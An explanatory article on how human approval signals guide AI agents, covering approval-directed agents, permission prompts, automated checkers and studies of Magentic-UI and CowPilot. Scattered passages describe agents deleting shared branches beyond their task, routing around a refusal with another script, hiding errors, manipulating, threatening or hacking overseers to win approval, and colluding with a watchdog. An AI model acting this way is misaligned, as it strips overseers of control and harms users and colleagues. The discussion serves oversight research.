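# Human approval signals in guiding how AI agents choose actions and search

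## What an approval signal is and where it enters an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. At most points in a task, several actions are possible, and an approval signal is one way to choose among them. An approval signal is any yes, no, score or ranking that expresses how much a person endorses an action, a plan or a step in a search, whether the agent has only proposed it or has already done it. The overseer is the person whose approval should guide the agent, often but not always its user. The approver is whoever or whatever gives the signal in practice, which may be the overseer, a hired rater or another model.

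Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work. Some branches are on the programmer's own machine and others are on a server shared with colleagues. Linuxize's *How To Delete a Local and Remote Git Branch* explains that these are separate objects, so deleting a local branch leaves the shared one in place. The agent could list the branches, which changes nothing, delete local ones, or delete shared ones, which might destroy a colleague's unfinished work. The example is adapted from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. It describes an agent that received this instruction, listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete, although the user may have meant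 only the local branches.

### The agent loop

A coding agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. The program puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as a shell command. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. For the branch request, the model might first return a command that lists branches and then, with the list in the prompt, a command that deletes some.

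An agent repeatedly observes, proposes, chooses and acts. Without guidance, it runs its own first proposal, so choosing is hardly a step. An approval signal makes choosing a separate event.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on its behaviour, supplies the vocabulary. An observation is what the agent receives at each step (here, the output of the last command). Its policy is the rule that produces the next action. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define it as a mapping from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at the task. A reward is a number attached to a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later ones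 discounted:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. For language-model agents most of the terms are often zero. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, for one, studies tasks in which *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) assigns a single reward at the end, for success.

Search means working out several possible continuations before committing to one. The agent generates a few candidate next actions, extends the promising ones by a further step, and drops the rest, so that the candidates form a tree. In the method known as tree of thoughts, which the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places in this framework, a language model can itself generate the successor actions. (The branches of such a tree have nothing to do with Git's.)

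### Approval, reward and value

Approval of an action is a judgement of whether it is a good thing to do, given its expected consequences. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes approval from reward and value, two other numbers that a learning agent may use and that are easily confused with it. Reward scores what happens at one step and ignores the future. Value estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes the action. Approval also takes the future into account, but it need not estimate any quantity. The paper requires only that approval rank actions by the person's preferences: if the person prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂), where δ is the approval.

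An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every old branch it removes and loses 20 points if colleagues discover, two steps later, that their work is gone. Let γ be 0.9. If the agent lists the branches first, it earns nothing now and removes six local branches at the next step. If it guesses from names and deletes at once, it removes four local branches and stops. If it deletes by pattern on the shared server, it removes six branches immediately and loses 20 points two steps later.

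| Next action | Reward now | Value | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the branches | 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | highest |
| Delete local branches by name | 4 | 4 | middle |
| Delete shared branches by pattern | 6 | 6 − 0.81 × 20 = −10.2 | lowest |

An agent that considered only the immediate reward would wreck the shared server. Ranking actions by value puts them in the right order, but requires an accurate forecast in points. The programmer giving approval also ranks them correctly, without knowing any of the numbers, by thinking "look first, and leave the server alone".

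Since approval already takes later consequences into account, the agent should not add up approvals over future steps as it would rewards. It should take the most approved action at each step, which means setting γ to 0 in the formula above. Researchers call this myopic optimisation. It relies on the overseer for foresight. The theoretical results of Uesato and colleagues assume a user who knows the environment well enough that following their approval step by step also yields the best total return. Leike and colleagues object to related forms of feedback, such as human estimates of value, because the user has to know roughly how to do the task, and an agent that follows such a user will rarely do much better than the user could. They would rather have people judge results, on the assumption that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. That assumption helps little with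 the branch request, because the colleague's work may be gone by the time there is a result to judge.

An approval signal can take several forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes ratings, which give a value to one item (yes or no, or a score from 1 to 10), from comparisons, which identify the better of two items or rank several. Comparisons are popular because researchers assume that people find them easier than absolute scores.

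A plain yes is also ambiguous, because it can mean "that is what I asked for" or merely "I don't mind". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguishes what a task authorises from what a person prefers. Booking a ride may be part of the assigned task, but the user may still want the agent to ask before it spends money. Conversely, a user may approve an action the task never called for.

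### Four points of entry

Approval can reach the branch-cleaning agent at four places.

The simplest approval signal is a veto before execution. For example, when an agent proposes a command that deletes shared branches, the program holds the command until the approver allows or rejects it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code returns a rejection message to the model in place of the tool's output, and the agent usually tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. A veto can block a proposed action but cannot add a new one, so if the agent never considers listing the branches first, refusals will not introduce that option. Some systems therefore let the user do more than veto. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes interfaces in which the user can edit an action before approving it or attach comments to a plan.

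Approval can also come earlier, as a choice of plan. The agent might offer to delete either local branches whose work is already in the main branch, or every branch untouched for ninety days, both on the machine and on the server. One decision then covers many actions, and the user can settle the scope before anything is deleted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, makes a similar recommendation, that agents confirm goal and scope before they start. But a plan is a summary, and after the user agrees to it, the agent still has to turn "old" into a date and a list of branch names.

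The third place approval enters is inside the search. The agent generates, for example, eight candidate commands, an approver scores each, and the agent keeps the best (best-of-n selection) or explores further from the best few. Ranking the options this way can promote a good one that the policy would seldom have put first. The scored items can be very small. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that always takes the action its overseer would rate highest, and suggests that the overseer of a chess program might rate its decisions about which part of the game tree to explore, but not the final move. No person could keep up with that many decisions, so in practice a model does the scoring. An agent that selects strongly on a model's scores starts to select for the model's mistakes (overoptimisation).

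Last, approval can serve as a training signal. Raters look at many earlier attempts at tidying repositories and score the actions in them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy. In the simplest version, which Uesato and colleagues take as their starting point, the update is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, d for the approval score and α for the size of the step. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the score decides how far to move, or, when it is negative, to move the other way. After enough such updates the agent rarely proposes deletions on a shared server at all. This changes the proposals themselves, whereas a veto, a choice of plan or a ranking leaves the policy as it was and picks among its outputs. The drawback is that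 nobody need be watching when the trained agent meets a repository unlike any that the raters saw.

### Who or what approves, and at what cost

A live person is the obvious approver, but also the slowest. In Yan's experiment, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds a decision, and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. That delay is tolerable for 18 actions, but Vorwerck (2026) points out in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or several run in parallel.

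People can do far worse than Yan's participants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one plainly dangerous command among the permission prompts of an ordinary coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The testers may have been careless because they worked in a throwaway environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that people's accuracy depends heavily on whether reviewing is their main task or interrupts other work.

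An approval model is trained to predict the approval that people would give. Most of the work is in collecting the judgements to train it on; afterwards it can score candidates faster than any person. This speed makes it practical to use approval in training. Leike and colleagues note that a learning agent can take weeks of real time to master a single Atari game, so human feedback on every interaction is usually impractical, and a model trained on a sample of the feedback has to supply the rest. The model's accuracy varies with how consistent the original judgements were and how closely the new case resembles the ones people judged. For example, a model trained on repositories with one owner has little relevant training data for a repository whose branches belong to six people.

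The remaining source is an automated stand-in, a program or model that applies instructions about what to allow without having learned any particular person's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and checks them against written rules. To save time, it first answers only yes or no, then reasons at length only about what the first pass flags. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

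That second figure rests on very few cases, and it varies widely with the request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers of three coding agents on operations tasks, including branch cleaning. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions, nearly all of which broke a limit that the request had never mentioned. A checker standing in for a person works quickly and does not tire, but it has no information about limits that nobody has stated.

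These sources can also be combined. In another arm of Yan's experiment, a model decided on harmless actions itself and passed ten of the 18 actions to the person, including all seven that overstepped. Total time fell to 120 seconds, and people blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest.

### From the user's goal to the agent's action

Approval signals are meant to keep an agent faithful, so that its actions serve the goals its user actually has, including limits the user never stated. Leike and colleagues similarly aim for behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions. An agent can complete a task without being faithful. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch still succeeds on a completion score. They classify what a request can leave open as the action, the object or the reach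 of the consequences. "Clean up old branches" leaves all three open. Cleaning up might mean deleting branches or only reporting them, "old" might refer to their date or to whether the work is finished, and the request doesn't limit the job to the programmer's own machine.

For approval to make an agent faithful, a chain has to hold:

user's goal → overseer's understanding of it → approval given → signal the agent receives → action chosen

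It can part at any link. Suppose the programmer wants only finished local branches gone.

The overseer's understanding of the goal may differ from the goal itself because the overseer may not be the person who set it. A team lead, for example, might assume that the server needs tidying too. Even a programmer who oversees their own agent may not have thought about the server until the question comes up. An automated approver has only the request and whatever context it receives, and must infer the rest.

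An overseer may know exactly what is wanted and still approve the wrong thing, through haste or because the command does not show its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a routine build command that deletes disposable files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the contents of a file that the approver never sees. A script called `cleanup.sh` could similarly delete either disposable branches or ones that are still needed.

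The signal an agent receives may not match what the person approved. Uesato and colleagues model this with a corruption function between the feedback a user gives and the feedback the agent observes. An approval model may predict a yes where the programmer would have said no. The software may treat consent to list the shared branches as consent to delete them. The agent's own actions may also change what the feedback channel reports, which is called tampering.

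An agent can also go wrong between receiving the signal and acting. It may receive a correct "no" and avoid the delete command, but then achieve the same result by running a script that prunes the server. It may get approval for a plan and drift from it at the fourth step. A policy trained on approval may have learned the wrong lesson, such as "never delete branches whose names contain *main*", and delete a colleague's branch that has a different name.

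## Taking the action an overseer would rate highest

In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems act as people intend, proposed an agent that would use approval for every choice it makes. The essay, which Arbital hosts, gives a rule with two parts. The agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

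a* = the action a that maximises E[ρ(a)]

Here ρ(a) is the rating the overseer would give to action a, and E averages over the agent's uncertainty about that rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed. Later work, including the training method *MONA*, has drawn on the idea.

The overseer rarely has to rate anything, because the rule concerns what the overseer *would* say. Suppose the agent contains a system that answers questions in plain English. For each action, the agent asks this system how the overseer would rate it from 0 to 1, given an understanding of the situation and a few hours to decide. For the branch request, it would ask this about each candidate command and run the one with the highest rating. Christiano also describes a harder case, in which the agent has only examples to learn from. The overseer occasionally enters ratings, sometimes for actions the agent did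 not take (as in Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval), and the agent predicts the rest. Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

An approval-directed agent predicts only how the overseer would rate each action, and leaves the overseer to weigh the outcomes. A goal-directed agent instead predicts the outcomes itself and picks the action that leads to the best one by its own measure.

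### The weaker party sets the limit

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the overseer would approve of it and the agent can predict this. Its decisions therefore can't be better than those the less capable of the two could make. Suppose a chess program has found a queen sacrifice that wins in twelve moves. The program will play something else if the overseer would still think the sacrifice a blunder after studying the position for hours, or if the overseer is a grandmaster who would see that it wins but the program can't predict this.

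Even so, a stand-in for the overseer's judgement is useful. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one person can guide many agents at once while doing something else. But Christiano wanted agents that could outdo an unaided overseer, and the simplest way to achieve this is to give the hypothetical overseer more time to think. The agent can predict what the overseer would say after hours of thought, even about a decision that nobody would really spend hours on. Someone who thought about a question for a very long time might end up with different priorities, so Christiano prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which is also easier to predict.

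The overseer can also rate small internal steps, such as a chess program's choices about which moves to explore. A person who could not name the best move may still see that a line of forced captures should be explored before a quiet pawn move. A program that makes billions of these choices well could play far better than the person whose judgement it predicts. Christiano argues that if the overseer's ratings are coherent, highly rated steps add up to behaviour the overseer would approve of.

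However, this removes a check on the system's decisions. Christiano accepts that a system built from approved steps may make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand, and counts that as an advantage. It probably is one in chess, because the result of the game shows whether the search went well. But someone who approves each step an agent takes in planning how to reorganise a company's database has no such result to go by, and must trust that the steps together produce a good plan.

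The overseer can become stronger. A hypothetical overseer may have powerful computers, assistants or hindsight. An existing agent can advise the overseer in real time, or act as overseer for its own successor. Christiano expects agents and overseers to improve together, as long as each overseer approves of the next and can recognise a real improvement.

In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more. Suppose an agent must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To guide it well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence. That is far easier than judging whole futures, which Christiano thinks would require people to become radically wiser first.

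Rating actions is still difficult when the agent knows more than any person. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned imitation of today's overseer cannot rate that plan, because that overseer does not know what the phrase means. Christiano would strengthen the overseer step by step, with AI assistants who explain the new concepts. Byrnes does not believe the algorithms Christiano proposed for this would work very well.

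### How to rate a risky bridge

An overseer who knows more than the agent causes a different problem. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and it believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best if the bridge will hold, and waiting is best if it won't, so the expected ratings are:

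crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

waiting: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The agent drives on, accepting a 1% chance of a collapse to avoid a delay. The overseer would have identified the right action in either case, but these ratings can't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

Now suppose, with invented figures, that the overseer gives 1 for a safe crossing, −1000 for a collapse and 0.9 for waiting:

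crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01

waiting: 0.9

The agent waits. Under these ratings, it would cross only if it put the chance of collapse below about one in 10,000. The same preferences can be expressed without a negative number on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for a collapse, about 0.9999 for waiting and 1 for a safe crossing. Few human raters would deduct only a ten-thousandth of a point for a wasted afternoon.

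Christiano's other remedy is to rate an action by what the agent knew when it chose. An overseer who can see that the bridge is sound would still give crossing a low rating if the agent didn't know that. This requires the overseer to understand the agent's evidence, whereas giving ratings that reflect the stakes requires the overseer to judge how bad each outcome would be. Christiano recommends doing both.

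Uesato and colleagues require only that approval rank actions correctly. The example shows that this is enough only if the agent can predict the ranking with certainty. Otherwise, the agent also needs to know how much better one action is than another, and it can't learn that from a plain yes or a choice of the better of two options.

### Leaving the hard questions to the overseer

Christiano is hopeful about the proposal partly because its designers have to settle little in advance. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake on its own. Its designers might also lock in other errors by accident, such as poor starting beliefs or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does whatever the overseer would favour. It can revise its own reasoning, and even change its overseer, if the overseer would approve. *Abstract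 approval-direction* applies this to shutdown. If the user would rate shutting down highest, the agent shuts down, even when it estimates that it could serve the user better by continuing to run.

Designers still have to decide who the overseer is and how the rating works. Christiano concedes that a wrongly specified overseer could be dangerous if it were intelligent, because it would have reason to approve only actions that look reasonable to the intended overseer, in order to keep its position. He thinks a mistaken specification is more likely to produce something harmless than an intelligent rival.

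The agent should leave the question of how to make decisions to its overseer. Oesterheld (2019) showed in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that whether it does so depends on what the overseer looks at before rating. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

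Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome one would expect after learning that one had taken it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so under this theory the player should take only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The choice cannot change what the closed box holds, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

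An approval-directed agent involves two such theories, because the overseer uses one to compute ratings and the agent uses one to maximise them. Let U be the value of how things turn out, a the action and o whatever the overseer observes about the world. The rating is then

evidential overseer: r = E[U | a, o]

causal overseer: r = E[U | do(a), o]

where do(a) means setting the action from outside, so that it carries no information about what the predictor foresaw.

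Suppose that the overseer sees the agent's choice but never the money. An evidential overseer then rates one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000. The choice directly causes the rating, so an agent that follows causal decision theory also takes one box. Now suppose that the overseer sees the money before rating. The rating is simply the amount, whichever theory the overseer holds, and a causal agent takes both boxes because that always adds $1,000. More generally, if the observation tells the overseer so much that the action adds nothing, the agent's expectation of the rating equals its own expectation of U, computed by its own theory. Oesterheld proves the result for every combination:

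| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Behaviour if the overseer sees the payoff | Behaviour if the overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Causal | Causal |
| Causal | Evidential | Causal | Evidential |
| Evidential | Causal | Evidential | Causal |
| Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential |

An overseer who wants humans to decide such questions must therefore rate actions before seeing how they turn out. This makes the ratings less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. The proof covers single decisions and overseers who rate by expected value, and Oesterheld grants that the two theories probably lead to the same choice in most situations. They may lead to different choices more often for software, because a program may have to deal with its own copy, a problem much like Newcomb's.

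### Careless ratings and the errors they leave

Christiano also expects an approval-directed agent to fail mildly. If an apathetic overseer would judge proposals only superficially, an agent that predicts those ratings would do careless work, and someone would soon notice. Christiano thinks a slightly wrong goal is worse, because a goal-directed agent would have a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. He allows that an approval-directed agent would also hide a mistake, but only if its overseer approved of hiding it.

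The comparison seems right about correction, since nothing in a slack agent resists it. But it doesn't limit the damage done before the correction, such as the loss of a colleague's branch.

Careless ratings also leave errors for the agent to find. The agent picks the highest-rated action, so if the overseer would badly overrate one action in a million, an agent that considers enough actions will find and choose it, even without any intention to deceive. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges a worse problem when the agent learns from real ratings, because training then favours actions that distort the overseer's judgement as soon as the overseer reads about them. According to the essay, some researchers think this makes the proposal unworkable.

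Byrnes, following an earlier discussion by Abram Demski, notes that an agent that maximises the evaluation a person will eventually give could gain by brainwashing that person. If the person's present judgement evaluates the plan instead, "brainwash the overseer" gets a low score. Byrnes compares this to pride in honesty. Someone who imagines how an admired friend would react to a deceitful plan may drop it, even though the deceit would win the friend's praise. This approach works against manipulation only if the overseer can recognise it in the plan.

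For those cases, Christiano proposes to use approval inside the agent. The agent would run a calculation because the overseer would rate the calculation itself highly, not because it leads to a highly rated action. No sensible overseer would approve of searching for proposals that people misjudge, so the agent would not do it, though it could still happen upon a bad proposal that looks good.

### Goals inside the predictor

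Christiano also uses approval-directed internal steps to answer a more basic objection, that an approval-directed agent still has goals. To predict ratings well, the agent must decide which calculations to run. If it chooses them because they improve its predictions, it is already pursuing the goal of predicting ratings, and a powerful system might pursue that goal in ways nobody would approve of.

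Christiano replies that the overseer's approval can guide these decisions too. For example, Christiano had written a function that used a crude rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. The alternative was to label some cases "use method A" or "use method B", train a model to predict the label, and have it request more labels when its prediction was uncertain. Approval cannot guide every decision, because working out whether the overseer would approve of moving a piece of data itself requires moving data. At some depth the program just follows instructions and simple heuristics, as a goal-directed program does.

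*Abstract approval-direction* states the two options more exactly. Let V(a) measure how good the overseer would consider the final action a. Either every internal decision aims at a high V(a), or each internal decision i has its own measure Vᵢ of how good the overseer would consider each option at that step. Christiano prefers separate measures but thinks a single V(a) would be tolerable. With a single V(a), a flaw in the agent's internal reasoning would be a problem only if it caused irreversible trouble while the agent was still working out one action, because a bad action would get a low score at the end. The essay gives one possible exception, in which someone extorts a component of the system, for instance by threatening the part that manages memory until it forgets a critical fact.

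Both options are hard to impose on a large neural network, because training produces its internal steps and nobody rates them individually. Christiano had already recognised a version of this problem in the 2014 essay. If developers search over agents as black boxes and keep those that behave well in tests, they have little control over the agents' internal workings, and an agent that maximises approval in the tests may not do so elsewhere. At the time, Christiano thought such a search was unlikely, but he later came to think that it could probably produce approval-directed agents.

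Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that pursues it. "Take the action the overseer would rate highest" is a proposed objective, but the dispute over internal goals is about what training produces, so even a perfect objective would not settle it. Hubinger doubts that inspection after training would expose a model that was actively deceiving its inspectors. For a related training scheme, Hubinger suggests a simpler check, which is whether the model picks its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences. An approval-directed agent ought to pass that check, because it should compare actions only by their predicted ratings.

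### Predicting a person in a new case

A predictor with no goals of its own can still be wrong about people. Christiano had argued that if an AI works safely while a human gives it instructions, then a version that predicts those instructions will also be safe, unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) objected that a prediction can seem absurd to a person and still be reasonable given the data. For example, suppose a human can look into ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, which is reasonable given the earlier answers but appals the human. The barrels stand for parts of human judgement that earlier examples don't determine.

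Yudkowsky worried more about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would make an important remark, such as "wait, whose branch is that?", about once in a hundred rounds. On any single round, the best guess is that the person says nothing. Although each guess is reasonable, a system that always makes the best guess will leave the remark out of all hundred rounds.

Christiano replies that the most dangerous mistakes are easy to avoid. Even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them, and an agent would have to be very bad at predicting humans to expect the overseer to endorse being killed. Simple misunderstandings should leave the agent inert. For deeper ones, the overseer can rate the action "consult the overseer" highly. The overseer should sometimes require consultation even when the agent has predicted correctly, so that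 the agent also asks when it is wrongly confident.

The bridge example partly answers the problem of the missing remark. An agent that averages over possible ratings still takes account of a 1% chance of a furious objection, provided that the ratings reflect how serious the objection would be. The barrels example is harder because nothing the predictor has seen suggests that the tenth case differs from the others. It may therefore give the objection almost no weight, and the agent may not ask. Present-day permission checkers are not approval-directed agents, but their record supports Yudkowsky's concern, since Yang and colleagues found that they often miss limits that the request never mentioned. Yudkowsky concluded that humans should stay in the loop because a reasonable prediction is most likely to differ from a person's actual judgment in unfamiliar cases.

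### A second learner that challenges proposals

A later essay by Christiano, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, describes a procedure that keeps a human in the loop with little human effort. Programmers could already write it as code, using two learning algorithms that can be called the proposer and the challenger.

1. The proposer outputs an action. With probability 99%, the system carries it out at once and moves on.
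2. In the remaining 1% of cases, the challenger first decides whether to object. If it does not, the system carries out the action and the challenger gets a payoff of 0.
3. If the challenger objects, the system holds the action and notifies a human operator.
4. The operator examines the proposal with the help of further approval-directed agents. These assistants work more cautiously, in that every action of theirs goes past a challenger.
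5. The operator gives the proposer +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and the challenger +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system drops the held action and asks the proposer for a new one.

If the challenger puts the probability that the operator will agree with a challenge at q, then challenging earns it q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and staying silent earns it 0. It should therefore challenge whenever q is above one half. The operator's workload stays small. Of 10,000 actions, about 100 reach the challenger, and if it challenges five of those, the operator has five to examine, plus any that arise from the assistants' own work.

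The scheme is a weak filter, because 99 actions in 100 go ahead unchecked. Its protection comes from training. Both algorithms learn only from scored cases, so they learn to act as if a score were coming. Once a proposer has learned this well, it behaves the same way whether or not anyone checks, but it can do plenty of harm before then.

Christiano lists three conditions for the scheme to work. First, the agent must be nearly as good at explaining its actions as it is at choosing them, which is difficult. For example, it is much easier to train a drone by how well it flies than to have it explain to an operator why a particular motor command was right. Second, the operator, with assistants, must be able to judge explanations as well as someone as intelligent as the agents could. Third, the agents must not be able to learn proposals that are useless but immune to criticism. Christiano once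 hoped to secure this last condition with a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent algorithm that would screen outputs before the operator saw them. He later dropped the idea because the more capable algorithms might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, and its limitations would then guarantee nothing.

Even if a programmer built the scheme, Christiano expected it to fall short of the best performance in most domains. He left open how well it would withstand manipulation by agents much more intelligent than their operators. If the proposer gives a deceptive explanation, the challenger or an assistant may rebut it. But no rebuttal arrives if the proposal threatens the operator, or compromises the operator's computer so that it registers approval before the challenger can respond.

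## Asking users to approve plans and actions

Most agents in use today stop at certain points, show the user what they are about to do, and wait for an answer, rather than predicting what an overseer would say after hours of thought. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way while it browses the web, runs code and handles files. Claude Code long asked its users for permission command by command. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default, but users can still choose to be prompted.

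### What triggers a request and what follows a refusal

Magentic-UI first asks the user to approve a plan. Its lead model, the Orchestrator, reads the task, asks the user about anything unclear, and drafts a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit, add or delete steps, request a new draft or type a comment, and nothing runs until the user accepts. For example, if someone wants a charger for a Surface laptop, the first step might be to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells the charger can change that step before the agent opens a page.

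Once work begins, a component called the action guard checks each proposed action. The developers labelled every type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The user has to approve file uploads, which are always irreversible, but scrolling goes ahead without approval because it never is. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since a click can open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask the user. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the user gets buttons to approve or reject the action, beside a live view of the browser, and can set the guard to ask before every action. The agent also needs permission to visit any website that isn't on the user's list of allowed sites.

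In Claude Code's manual mode, a prompt shows the proposed command, and the user allows or refuses it. Users can see fewer prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing rules that allow certain types of commands. The agent can also present a plan for approval.

After a refusal, the agent needs to know what the user would prefer. In Claude Code's manual mode, a refusal interrupts the agent, and the user can then tell it what to do instead. When the automated check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return. Magentic-UI's guard offered only approval or rejection, and in a trial four of the twelve users wanted a third option. A refusal without an explanation carries little information. A programmer who refuses to let the agent delete the shared branches may mean "only the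 local ones", "not until Friday" or "stop tidying altogether", and the agent has to guess which.

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets users demonstrate what the agent should do instead of its proposed action. The agent highlights the button it intends to click and explains why. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the agent clicks. If the user pauses it, the extension records what the user does on the page, and a language model turns the clicks and keystrokes into a list of actions, which the agent reads when the user lets it resume. A demonstration gives the agent far more information than a "no", but silence counts as approval, so a user who steps away approves every action.

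### One plan, every action, or only what cannot be undone

Suppose an agent runs 40 commands to clean up branches, and two of them permanently delete something. The user makes one decision to approve the plan, 40 to approve every action, or two to approve only the irreversible actions.

Correcting a misunderstanding in the plan wastes the least time, because the agent has not yet spent minutes or hours on the wrong job. But the research institute Data & Society (2026) describes a goal-plan-execution gap, in which things can go wrong both when the agent turns the goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents fail in the second way, by doing more within a step than its description implied. They also expect plan editing to become too laborious as plans grow longer.

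Having users approve every action closes that gap, since they see the exact command that will run. The new difficulty is that they see each command by itself. For example, command 23 might delete every branch named in a file that command 22 wrote, but the prompt would show only the file's name.

If the agent asks only about irreversible actions, the user can give each request more attention. Users of Magentic-UI mostly wanted this. They endorsed guards on payments, emails and subscriptions, while six of the twelve thought it pointless to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. However, many bad choices spoil the result even if they are easy to undo. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, reports that users were frustrated when agents asked them to confirm an order but had already chosen among several valid options without consulting them. When asked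 to confirm, the user may not know that there was a choice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends asking for confirmation whenever an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

In practice, people combine these methods. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

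### Gains over autonomous runs

Agents succeed more often with a person involved, but the experiments that measured this let the person do much more than approve.

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of common kinds of website. Three of the paper's authors acted as users. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the agent completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% when a user could step in. The users performed an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps per task. A person working without the agent needed 9.9 steps on average and completed 89% of the tasks.

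The gain over the agent alone is large, but the gain over the person alone is fewer than two tasks in 27, and people who build a system are unusually good at noticing when it goes wrong. Results from a much weaker agent, built on a small Llama model, show more clearly how much the success depended on the person. This agent completed 4% of the tasks alone and 81% with a user, who had to perform nearly half of the steps. The person completed more tasks without any help, so the agent was a hindrance.

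Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with a language model in place of the user, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and running code. The simulated user commented on plans, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied an answer if the agent produced none. One version of the simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agent's. The other ran on the same model as the agent but had notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

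| Experiment | Agent alone | With a user |
|---|---|---|
| CowPilot, GPT-4o, human user | 48% | 95% |
| CowPilot, small Llama model, human user | 4% | 81% |
| Magentic-UI, simulated user with a stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% |
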